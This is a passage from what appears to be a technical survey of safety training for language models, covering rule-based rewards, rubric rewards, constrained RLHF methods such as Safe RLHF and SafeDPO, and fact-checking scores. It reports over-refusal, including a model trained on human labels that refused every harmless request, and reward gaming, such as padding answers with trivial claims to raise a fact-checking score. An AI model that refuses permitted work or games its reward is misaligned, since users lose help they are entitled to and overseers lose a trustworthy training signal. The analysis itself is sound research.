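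The team broke the policy down into 21 yes-or-no statements called propositions. One is that the response contains a short apology. Another, very close to the health assistant's second rule, is that it contains judgmental language criticising the user's request or values. A fixed language model, called the grader, reads the conversation, a proposition and a few worked examples, then replies yes or no. The system records the probability of each reply, so a borderline refusal might get 0.6 for "judgmental" instead of a simple yes or no.

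Rules then sort combinations of propositions into five tiers. For a hard refusal, the ideal answer apologises, declines and adds nothing else. A refusal with a small flaw of style comes next, a judgmental one is lower, and an answer with disallowed content is at the bottom. To get the probability that an answer belongs to a tier, the system multiplies the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescales the results so that the five tiers add up to one. The tier probabilities and the individual proposition probabilities together make 18 to 23 numbers, depending on the kind of request. The total reward is

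R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons, each φ is one of those numbers, and each w is its weight.

To find the weights, the team had a language model write four answers of known quality to each of several thousand prompts. For a request that deserves a hard refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the disallowed content. For every pair in which answer *a* belongs above answer *b*, the fitting procedure reduces a hinge loss:

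max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose a user asks how to get opioids without a prescription, and the helpfulness model scores working instructions at 3 and a polite refusal at 1. The loss is then 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If the rule term adds 1.5 to the refusal and subtracts 1.5 from the instructions, the refusal totals 2.5, the instructions total 1.5, and the loss falls to zero. With so few weights to fit, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough.

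The rules therefore enter training as an extra reward term, not a hard constraint, so nothing limits how often the policy may break them. Their weights stay fixed while the policy changes and, like any fixed penalty, can become too small if the helpfulness model starts to overrate a bad answer. The weights are still better informed than a guess, because they are fitted to correct this particular helpfulness model's rankings. OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it tunes the rule term to affect the final score no more than necessary, which leaves the reward model to judge things like writing style.

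Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for the ideal tier down to −1 for disallowed content. The appendix table with the results appears to have two column headings swapped, since it contradicts the paper's own text. With the headings corrected, the percentages for a mid-sized policy are:

| Weights | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | Hard refusals in ideal style |
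|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 |
| Set by hand | 96.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| Set by hand, ten times larger | 98.6 | 87.7 | 67.5 |

Fitting the weights reduced over-refusal and improved the style of refusals, but it didn't make the policy safer. A developer who cares most about preventing disallowed content might prefer the large hand-set weights.

The method also needs a capable grader. On 518 answers that the researchers labelled, the largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, got 93.6 percent of propositions right on average. Graders trained with about 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001 percent as much computing power got 74.8, 68.1 and 43.8 percent right, respectively. The largest judged the "judgmental" proposition correctly 91 percent of the time.

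Policies trained with weaker graders were about as safe but refused more harmless requests, possibly because the combined reward was less accurate on those requests. With the smallest grader, it ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 33 percent of comparisons for harmless requests, but in 5 percent for requests that deserved a hard refusal. With the largest grader, both rates were below 2 percent.

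### Safer or more useful?

The main experiment compared three large models. One trained for helpfulness only, one also used safety data labelled by people, and one used the rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
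| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it falls sharply if either is low. The model trained with rule-based rewards had the highest F1. The model trained with human safety labels was the safest of the three, but it refused so many harmless questions that its F1 was lower than that of the model with no safety training. F1 gives equal weight to refusing a harmless question and producing disallowed content, though few developers would consider them equally bad.

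The safety percentages also look better than they are because they include answers to harmless questions. Only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal. The rule-trained model's 2.7 percent shortfall is about ten answers. If all ten were responses to those 70 prompts, the model failed on one in seven of the requests it should have refused.

Automated tests gave the same ordering. Mu and colleagues took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and checked the models' answers with Llama Guard 2, an outside safety classifier. It rated as safe 98.8 percent of answers from the model trained with human labels, 95.2 percent from the rule-trained model and 85.7 percent from the helpfulness-only model. On XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), the rule-trained model answered 99.5 percent and the model trained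 with human labels answered 95.5 percent. All three models scored similarly on four general capability tests.

OpenAI says it has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4. It recommends them for behaviour that explicit rules can define and suggests combining them with human feedback for more subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay.

### The model that refused everything

The human-labelled model in that comparison was a second attempt. The first refused every harmless request in the evaluation set, and so got a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues traced the problem to missing examples of bad refusals. They had asked labellers to collect varied answers to each prompt, but hadn't said how many harmless prompts should include a refusal to be rated poorly. Only a third of the harmless prompts had one. The data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones,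 and the reward model scored refusals of harmless questions almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up just 1 percent of the reward model's training set, but that was enough to make the policy refuse harmless requests.

The team repaired the data by hand, replacing one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The retrained model refused 15 percent of harmless requests in the human evaluation.

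Mu and colleagues take this as evidence that instructions can get lost when a developer turns them into data for a reward model. The labellers' guidelines described good and bad answers in detail, but the reward model was trained only on the rankings, which included few examples of a mistake the policy later made. A grader that is given the rules during training doesn't need such examples, so it can penalise the policy the first time it refuses a harmless question. Labels can also introduce preferences that nobody wrote down. In another of the team's experiments, some labellers favoured answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other countries.

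The story shows that a learned reward can go badly wrong when its data has a gap, but the comparison doesn't show that learning caused the remaining difference. The reward model learned from people's ratings, while the rule-based reward used a language model's verdicts, so both the source of the judgments and the way they entered training changed. The team had also designed the synthetic answers for fitting the weights to cover the whole range from ideal to unacceptable, while the human data wasn't designed that way.

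The two models also started reinforcement learning from different example answers, chosen or written by people for one model and by a language model for the other. These examples affect the results. In the mid-sized experiments, with the appendix headings corrected, 84.9 percent of answers were free of disallowed content after helpfulness training alone. Adding synthetic examples and safety prompts raised this to 89.2 percent, and then adding the rule reward raised it to 94.5 percent, so nearly half of the improvement came without the rule reward.

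A cleaner result comes from adding the rule term to the overcautious reward model trained on human data. This raised the share of harmless requests that the mid-sized policy answered from 75.3 to 91.7 percent, but lowered its safety score from 99.3 to 96.2 percent. Both policies started from the same kind of examples, so the rule term caused the change and can evidently correct a learned reward that has gone wrong.

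But none of the runs used the same judgments both directly and as training examples for a reward model. Mu and colleagues had thousands of prompts with four answers each, ranked by the written rules, so they could have trained an ordinary reward model on those rankings and used it in place of the grader. If the resulting policy had also refused too much or broken more rules, the case for applying rules directly would be much stronger.

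### Checklists against overall scores

Research since then has mostly moved from a fixed set of safety rules to criteria written for each prompt. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, generated checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat. They collected answers of varying quality, then asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model, to list the ways an answer could fail and to weight each item. The same model scored pairs of answers from 0 to 100 on every item, and they averaged 25 attempts at each score to reduce noise. They also used a program's result where one could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word.

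The researchers kept the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on some item and used DPO to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, towards the better answer in each pair. They repeated the process with other ways of picking the better answer. One used the same 72-billion-parameter judge with a nearly identical prompt but no checklist. Two others used existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The scores were:

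| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Judge with checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| Same judge, overall score | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |

The first two benchmarks test whether a model meets detailed requirements, and the last two test general quality. The FollowBench figure is the share of cases in which an answer met every requirement, and the AlpacaEval figure is adjusted for length. The checklist improved every score, and it was the only one of these signals to raise the average on IFEval, a test of formatting instructions. The paper's title claims more than the table supports, because Skywork beat the checklist on both general benchmarks, by more than four points on AlpacaEval.

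Comparing the two uses of the 72-billion-parameter judge is most informative, because the judge, prompts and training method stayed the same. The programs explain only part of the checklist's advantage. Without them, training on the checklist still gave a FollowBench score of 73.8, compared with 70.3 for training on the judge's overall score. One example from the paper shows how an overall score can fail. A user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", and the judge gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a jumble of several languages. With a checklist that asked whether the text was an accurate and complete translation, the same judge gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

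However, this experiment provides little evidence about whether a reward model loses information from the rules it learns. The checklist scores were first turned into preference pairs, as the principles were in Constitutional AI, and DPO then trained the model on those pairs. Skywork and ArmoRM had also learned from other people's data, and both are much smaller than the judge. On RewardBench, which tests how well a scorer predicts people's preferences, the checklist did worse than Skywork. It scored 71 percent in the safety category, compared with Skywork's 93, though Viswanathan and colleagues say they didn't design their method to replace safety training. Grading everything also took about four days on eight high-end graphics cards.

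In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the criteria directly during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, and GPT-4o mini judged every answer. For each question, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items, often using a reference answer. In one of their medical examples, a patient with severe acidosis needs sodium bicarbonate, and the standard formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents. The rubric requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours and to explain the risk of giving the full dose at once.

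In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The team compared this with ratings given without a rubric, testing the trained models on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench:

| | Rating without a rubric | Rating with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| With a reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, the judge saw either the reference answer or a rubric based on it. Rubrics helped in both rows, but so did the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric significantly beat the ratings based on a reference answer, which is hard to reconcile with a lead of 0.3 points. Rubrics written by doctors scored 34.8 percent, about the same as the generated ones.

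Writing down criteria seems to have improved the judge's use of knowledge it already had. In another of the paper's experiments, GPT-4o mini wrote the rubrics without reference answers and also acted as the judge. The trained model scored 32.7 percent, almost nine points more than when the same judge had no rubric. This makes it less likely that rubrics help only because a more capable model wrote them and passed on knowledge the judge lacked.

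Gunjal and colleagues found that a generic list of criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Adding up separate verdicts with fixed weights did slightly worse overall than letting the judge weigh the items, although the sum is easier to inspect. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which may favour models trained on them, but the best rubric method still improved on plain ratings by a relative 7 percent on a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues didn't compare rubrics with a trained reward model.

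### The same grader in both forms

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, come closer to the missing comparison. They used GPT-4.1 to write rubrics and, in an appendix, also had it choose between pairs of answers to train a reward model. Both rewards then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical questions with GRPO. GPT-4.1 judged how often the result beat Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model:

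| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, from the starting model's answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, from Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model, from both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of Gemini 2.5 Pro answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined with four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

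A rubric written from the prompt alone did no better than the basic reward model. Rubrics did better only after GPT-4.1 had compared strong answers and written new criteria to tell them apart. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and each earned 18 of 20 points. GPT-4.1 then added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the answers met it.

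Zhang and colleagues explain why distinctions among the highest-scoring answers matter so much. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the ideal policy boosts an answer that scores 1 about 148 times as much as one that scores 0.5, so training depends heavily on which answers score highest, and mistakes among poor answers have little effect. A rubric that gives many good answers the same score can't help the policy choose the best of them.

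When the extra material was a pair of Gemini 2.5 Pro answers per prompt, the rubric beat the reward model on both measures. But the two rewards still had different graders during training. GPT-4.1 mini checked the rubric items, whereas the reward model was an 8-billion-parameter network trained on 5,000 pairs, or 10,000 when it used both sources. Zhang and colleagues note that other teams have successfully trained reward models on up to 20 million examples. Their result favours rubrics when data is scarce, as it often is in specialised fields, but does not show whether a well-trained reward model would perform as well.

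An earlier experiment more directly compared using a language model's judgments as rewards with training a reward model on them. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) first had a language model compare answers and trained a reward model on its choices. In the second version, they skipped the reward model and had a language model rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the direct version performed better. Lee, Phatale and colleagues argue that a reward model goes stale because it learns from the starting policy's answers, which the new answers resemble less and less as training continues. Developers can retrain the reward model as the policy changes, but this takes time.

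This is the best evidence that something is lost when a developer distils judgments into a reward model. It isn't decisive for written rules, because the language model rated overall quality rather than checking a list of specific requirements. The format of the judgments also changed, from choosing between two answers to rating one.

Some developers now train the grader but keep the written rules. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter verifier, trained on the judgments of a 32-billion-parameter model, that marks each criterion in a rubric as met or not met. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a cheaper judge that was trained on a strong model's scores and explanations because running the strong model throughout reinforcement learning would have cost too much. It reports that this preserved the quality of the signal, and that good rubrics often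 improved agreement with human experts more than a stronger judge did.

These graders learn from examples, but they still take the rules as input each time they score an answer, as Sparrow's rule reward model did. A developer can therefore edit a rule without collecting new labels, provided the grader generalizes to wording that wasn't in its training data.

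## Does constrained optimisation keep safety rules better than a weighted reward?

Published comparisons don't show that constrained optimisation keeps safety rules better than a weighted reward. In 2023, the Safe RLHF project found that a multiplier that changed during training did better than seven fixed weights, but the test had serious weaknesses. Most later studies compare one constrained method with another. Two of the methods that reportedly beat Safe RLHF keep the multiplier fixed while the policy trains, so they are using a weighted reward with a well-chosen weight. Constraints can still help a developer find that weight without training a model for every candidate weight.

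In nearly all of this work, a learned network or a set of human labels defines harm. The studies therefore test how to combine a safety signal with a helpfulness signal. They don't test whether an outside checker, such as the health assistant's evidence search, does better than a learned one.

### Safe RLHF and its seven rivals

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) first changed how people label data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers ordinarily give one overall preference, which is awkward when a user asks how to become a serial killer, because the fuller answer follows the request better and the refusal is safer. In this study, labellers marked an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69 percent of the time on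 helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

The team trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They trained the cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safe-or-unsafe labels, which pushed scores above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. In the first round, the cost model correctly classified 95.6 percent of test answers as safe or unsafe but ranked only 74.5 percent of pairs correctly. Its classification accuracy was about 85 percent in the next two rounds.

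Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to cost at most zero. They considered that too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. PPO updates the policy, and the multiplier follows a moving average of the cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the design to models that also take images, gives the multiplier's update as

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ,

where J is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit and α is a step size. The logarithm keeps λ positive, and the extra λ on the right makes a high multiplier change faster. With α = 0.1 and an excess of 2, a multiplier of 1 rises by 22 percent, while a multiplier of 4 more than doubles. Training also divides the combined signal by 1 + λ, so a multiplier of 3 gives the cost three-quarters of the weight.

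To test whether changing the multiplier during training mattered, Dai and colleagues also trained models on the reward minus ν times the cost, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still improved them less than Safe RLHF did. The paper plots this difference but doesn't give a number for it.

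This is the most direct evidence for a changing multiplier, but it doesn't rule out a fixed weight working just as well. With a KL penalty and unchanging reward and cost models, some fixed weight should give the same ideal policy as the constraint. That weight may have been one the team didn't try, such as 0.7 or 3. A better test would be to train a new model with the weight fixed at the value where the multiplier settles. If the new model did worse, that would show that changing the multiplier during training helps, perhaps because it penalises harm heavily early on and less later.

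The helpfulness scores are also doubtful. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, point out that Dai and colleagues measured helpfulness and safety on the same adversarial prompts. In their own early trials, Wachi and colleagues noticed that judges rated some safety-trained models, including the second Safe RLHF model, as more helpful than people thought they were. If a judge rates refusals as helpful, a model can raise both its safety and helpfulness scores by refusing.

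*Safe RLHF* reports a larger main result, but it is weaker evidence about constraints. According to human labellers, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent over three rounds of training. Each round used new preference data and new reward and cost models, and from the second round researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that succeeded. A fixed weight might have worked as well with the same data and models.

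Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the cost signal matters a great deal. Training improved harmlessness much less when the cost was the raw output of a safety classifier. A developer may therefore gain more by improving the cost model than by changing how the multiplier is updated.

### Constraints without reinforcement learning

PPO keeps several large networks in memory, and its objective changes whenever the multiplier does. Several teams have tried to meet the same limits with DPO instead, but DPO never calculates a reward from which a penalty could be subtracted.

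Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) avoid this problem in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* by changing the labels. Their method, C-DPO, still needs a reward model and a cost model. It scores both answers in each pair as reward minus λ times cost, then picks a new winner at random, with the higher-scoring answer more likely to win. Suppose instructions for getting opioids without a prescription have a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a polite refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. With λ = 0.4, the scores are 2.2 and 1.8, so the instructions win about 60 percent of the time. With λ = 1, the scores are 1 and 3, and the refusal wins 88 percent of the time. After training on the new labels, the developer measures the policy's average cost, adjusts λ and repeats the process.

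For any given λ, the familiar formula gives the ideal policy, with r − λc in place of the reward. Liu and colleagues prove that DPO reaches this policy if there are enough relabelled pairs and they fit the scores perfectly. The proof doesn't cover an ordinary, finite dataset. Their results, as measured by learned reward and cost models, were:

| Training | Built on | Average reward | Average cost |
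|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | Llama 2 | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness | Llama 2 | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | Llama 2 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | Llama 2 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | Alpaca | 0.39 | −11.64 |

With a limit of zero, C-DPO at λ = 0.4 gets almost four points more reward than Safe RLHF, and its average cost is still within the limit. However, Alpaca comes from the older LLaMA model, so the starting model may explain some or all of the gap. The costs at λ = 0.4 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.7. If they followed a bell curve, about 49 percent of the answers would be on the unsafe side of zero.

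C-DPO needs another round of training whenever λ changes. Huang and colleagues avoid this by finding λ before any training, with the one-shot method whose formula is

D(λ) = β E_x[ln E_y[e^((r + λh)/β)]].

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer from the starting model, and h is the answer's safety score minus the average score that the developer requires. The best λ minimises D, and with a single rule, finding it is an easy search over one number. In effect, the method weights each sampled answer by e^((r + λh)/β) and raises λ until the weighted average safety score reaches the required level. The developer then trains once with DPO, on pairs labelled by r + λh.

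Huang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each of eight safety margins. The models came close to the predicted safety scores. However, the researchers used the same Safe RLHF cost model to set λ, label the pairs and check the results, so the close match confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the answers are safe. In an evaluation by GPT-4 Turbo, which was not used in training, the method had the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety of those tested, including Safe RLHF.

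The calculation uses only answers that appear in the sample. If the starting model gives a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 tries, 128 samples have an 88 percent chance of containing none. Training could still make that kind of answer common, and the estimate of λ would not account for it.

Huang and colleagues also have a version for developers without reward or safety models. It uses DPO to train one policy for helpfulness and another for each safety property, then calculates the scores from how far each policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and makes the trade-off when the model answers.

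SACPO, a method by Wachi and colleagues, also doesn't train a reward or cost model. Because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b, the ideal constrained policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by one factor for helpfulness and another for safety, so a developer can apply the factors one after the other. The first stage runs DPO on helpfulness pairs. The second stage uses the resulting model as its starting model and runs DPO on safety pairs, with the KL weight β divided by λ.

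The two-stage method gives exactly the right policy if both stages reach their ideal solutions and λ is correct. Wachi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a real policy can fall short of the safety requirement, assuming that the true reward and safety scores are linear functions of the same known features. But the limit grows exponentially with the combined error in the estimated reward, safety score and multiplier. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 multiplies the limit by about 7, and an error of 0.5 by about 22,000. The theorem shows which estimates have to be accurate, but the limit would rarely be tight enough to assure a regulator that a model is safe.

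The order of the two stages sometimes affected the results, although in theory it shouldn't, and Wachi and colleagues aren't sure why. They tried a range of fixed values for λ rather than adjusting it during training, because measurements of a language model's performance are too noisy. They also averaged the parameters of the helpful model with those of an overcautious one to make intermediate models, which let them adjust the balance between helpfulness and caution without more training.

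GPT-4 compared the models' helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and their safety on 83 adversarial ones. Using separate prompts avoids the double credit for refusals. SACPO's better versions beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and safety. They used the same data as the first Safe RLHF model and less data than the second and third.

SACPO and the one-shot method both keep the multiplier λ fixed during training. Huang and colleagues calculate it for the one-shot method, while Wachi and colleagues try several values for SACPO and compare the results. Both methods beat Safe RLHF, which changes λ during training, even though Dai and colleagues found that a changing multiplier worked better than a fixed one. Both also replaced PPO with DPO, which could explain the difference. Still, a changing multiplier seems unlikely to be a large advantage when two methods did better without one.

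### Giving unsafe answers no probability at all

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the stricter goal that Dai and colleagues relaxed, in which every answer must be safe. It assigns unsafe answers a reward of minus infinity, so the ideal policy gives them zero probability and weights the safe ones by their helpfulness as usual. This works more like a filter on each answer than a limit on the average.

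The method needs only pairs ranked for helpfulness, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places, so a polite refusal would now rank above the opioid instructions. If both are unsafe, Kim and colleagues discard the pair. They then train the policy with DPO, adding a margin that encourages a wider gap when only one answer is safe.

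Kim and colleagues prove that this has the same ideal solution as the strict constraint, provided the starting model gives safe answers at least some minimum probability on every prompt. The margin doesn't change the ideal solution, in which unsafe answers already have zero probability. It may still matter in real training, where unsafe answers keep some probability. *BSO* (2026) calls the margin a heuristic because it doesn't follow from the original objective.

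The guarantee covers the ideal policy, but real training used about 27,000 pairs, which can't represent every unsafe answer a model might give. DPO can also shift probability to answers that nobody has rated, as the toy example with answers A, B and C showed. Some of the safe-or-unsafe labels may be wrong, and a mislabelled answer moves to the wrong side of its pair.

Kim and colleagues started SafeDPO and their own run of Safe RLHF from the same 7-billion-parameter model, which makes their comparison fairer than C-DPO's. In slides about the work, they report nearly 100 percent safety but acknowledge that it came "at the cost of conservativeness". An unofficial summary of *SafeDPO* reports 96.87 percent harmless answers and training 25 times faster than Safe RLHF. *SafeDPO* also reports that deleting pairs with an unsafe winner isn't enough. SACPO is the only baseline that resembles a tuned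 weighted sum.

A model with a high overall score can still do badly in one area, such as children's doses in the health assistant. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, find that methods with a single safety score can produce models that look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a few categories of harm. They give each category its own constraint and a margin that adapts during training.

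### Fixed penalties and stricter limits

Critics of Lagrangian training say it is unstable, needs a lot of tuning and meets its limit only on average. Pandit and colleagues respond with Certifiable Safe RLHF, which puts a fixed penalty on the excess over the limit. It has no multiplier to update, which removes one source of instability. But the penalty switches fully on or off as the measured average crosses the limit, so a noisy batch could still disturb training.

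The guarantee also requires a larger penalty than Pandit and colleagues use. If rewards can reach 10 and the developer will accept an excess of 0.01, the theorem requires a penalty weight of at least 1,000. They use a moderate weight, and their experiments suggest that this is enough to keep safety high. That may well be true, but the evidence comes from experiments on their models, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

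Human evaluators preferred Certifiable Safe RLHF's answers in about 60 percent of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the cost model. They trained the new one directly on harmful-or-harmless labels because they found that Safe RLHF's version was sensitive to alarming words. It had rated the refusal "No—social engineering is dangerous and unethical; do not attempt it" as unsafe. The preference could therefore come from the new cost model, the fixed penalty or both. Under the new labels, any information with a possible malicious use is unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, which could lead to over-refusal.

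Chittepu and colleagues answer the objection about averages with HC-RLHF, their method that tests the finished policy on held-back prompts. The stricter limit it applies during training is

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ limit,

where K is larger when the developer wants more confidence and smaller when there is more data. If the average is −2, the standard deviation is 10 and K is 0.3, the left side equals 1. The policy then fails a limit of zero during training, even though its average cost is below zero.

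Chittepu and colleagues prove that the procedure releases a policy over the limit no more often than the developer allows. They assume that the average test cost follows a bell curve and that users will send the same kinds of prompts as before. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an allowed failure rate of 10 percent, every policy passed the test and none was over the limit. Even if the trials were independent, 30 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5 percent, so these results only just support the claim.

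The comparison of HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the same reward and cost models for both methods. In a single trial at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 then compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless 46 percent of the time and Safe RLHF's 29 percent. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful 55 percent of the time and Safe RLHF's 30 percent, with the rest tied on both measures. Some of the gain in harmlessness may come from training against a stricter limit, which a developer could also set in Safe RLHF.

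A more basic problem with HC-RLHF is that Chittepu and colleagues trained its cost model only on comparisons, without the safe-or-unsafe labels that made zero the border between safe and unsafe answers in Safe RLHF. The test can show that the average cost is below zero, but a cost below zero doesn't necessarily mean that an answer is safe. The same model also scores answers in training and in the test, so an unsafe answer that it wrongly gives a low cost passes both.

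RAD, the later method from Chittepu and colleagues that limits the whole spread of costs, has somewhat better evidence. They trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen models three times for each version, with the same reward and cost models as Safe RLHF and a matching target for reducing costs. The versions differ in which part of the spread they emphasise. The training cost model judged how many answers were safe. GPT-4o mini also compared the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that played no part in training:

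| Emphasis in RAD | Safe answers | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers equally | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| One point in the spread | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Only the worst answers | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising steeply towards the worst | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93 percent of the time, so two versions of RAD did worse by this measure, although Chittepu and colleagues describe RAD's improvement as consistent. The version that treats all answers equally is most like Safe RLHF, which limits the average, and it did no better on HarmBench. Putting more weight on the worst answers seems to help a little, by about eight points in the last row, but results varied by several points between training runs. The version based only on the worst answers was also somewhat less helpful, as measured by the reward model.

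Both RAD and Safe RLHF adjust a multiplier during training, so comparing them tests which harms to limit. A developer could also put a fixed penalty on the worst answers and tune its weight, but Chittepu and colleagues did not test that option. They compared RAD only with Safe RLHF and the starting model.

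## Can a fact-checker serve as the training reward?

Factual accuracy is easier to check externally than harmlessness. Researchers first built automatic fact-checkers to test finished models, and several teams have since used the scores in training. In the best-known study, training on these scores made answers much more accurate. But a fact-checker alone also rewards true but irrelevant statements, so the reward for that study's main model also included a judge's score for overall quality. Attempts to get the same gains with other models or with less training have had mixed results.

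### Checking an answer claim by claim

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that later checkers follow. A language model splits an answer into atomic facts, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. For each fact, a search tool retrieves passages from a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, and a language model checks whether they support it. The score is the answer's factual precision, the share of its atomic facts that are supported.

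The health assistant might write, "Antibiotics won't cure your cold, because viruses cause colds. They clear up strep throat within an hour." Medical sources support both claims in the first sentence but not the claim in the second, so the precision is 67 percent. Scoring whole sentences would be cruder, since Min and colleagues found that 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

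FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong dose lowers the score as much as a wrong date. It also excludes refusals and doesn't penalise omissions. One of the paper's examples is an accurate biography of Mary I of England that omits how she got back into the line of succession.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adapted the method to ordinary questions. Their checker skips advice, opinions and hypotheticals, which no source could confirm. It searches Google for each remaining claim and passes up to ten results to a language model. It also gives credit for saying enough. If S is the number of supported claims and P is the precision, then

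R = min(S/K, 1) and F1@K = 2PR / (P + R),

where K is the median number of claims that a group of models makes in answer to that kind of question. With K = 20, an answer consisting of one true claim has perfect precision but an F1@K of only 0.10. An answer with 20 supported claims out of 30 scores 0.80. However, R only counts claims and takes no account of whether they are the ones the user needed. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) objects that such methods score what a model chooses to say, not what a rich answer should contain, and adds a rubric for each question to cover the difference.

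### Errors and costs at each step

The first step is splitting an answer into claims, and the same answer can be split in different ways. Song and colleagues found that an earlier checker, SAFE, turned one sentence about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, including "Longwood House is a place." A model in training could easily raise its precision by padding its answers with claims like these. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's 93 percent of the time. But when Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, they got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

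The search step often finds nothing decisive. When people read 320 claims alongside VeriScore's search results, they judged that the results supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted 3 percent and left the other 42 percent unsettled. VeriScore counts unsettled claims as unsupported. One such claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. It may well be true, but no search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era. The score also depends on the source. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims from biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points.

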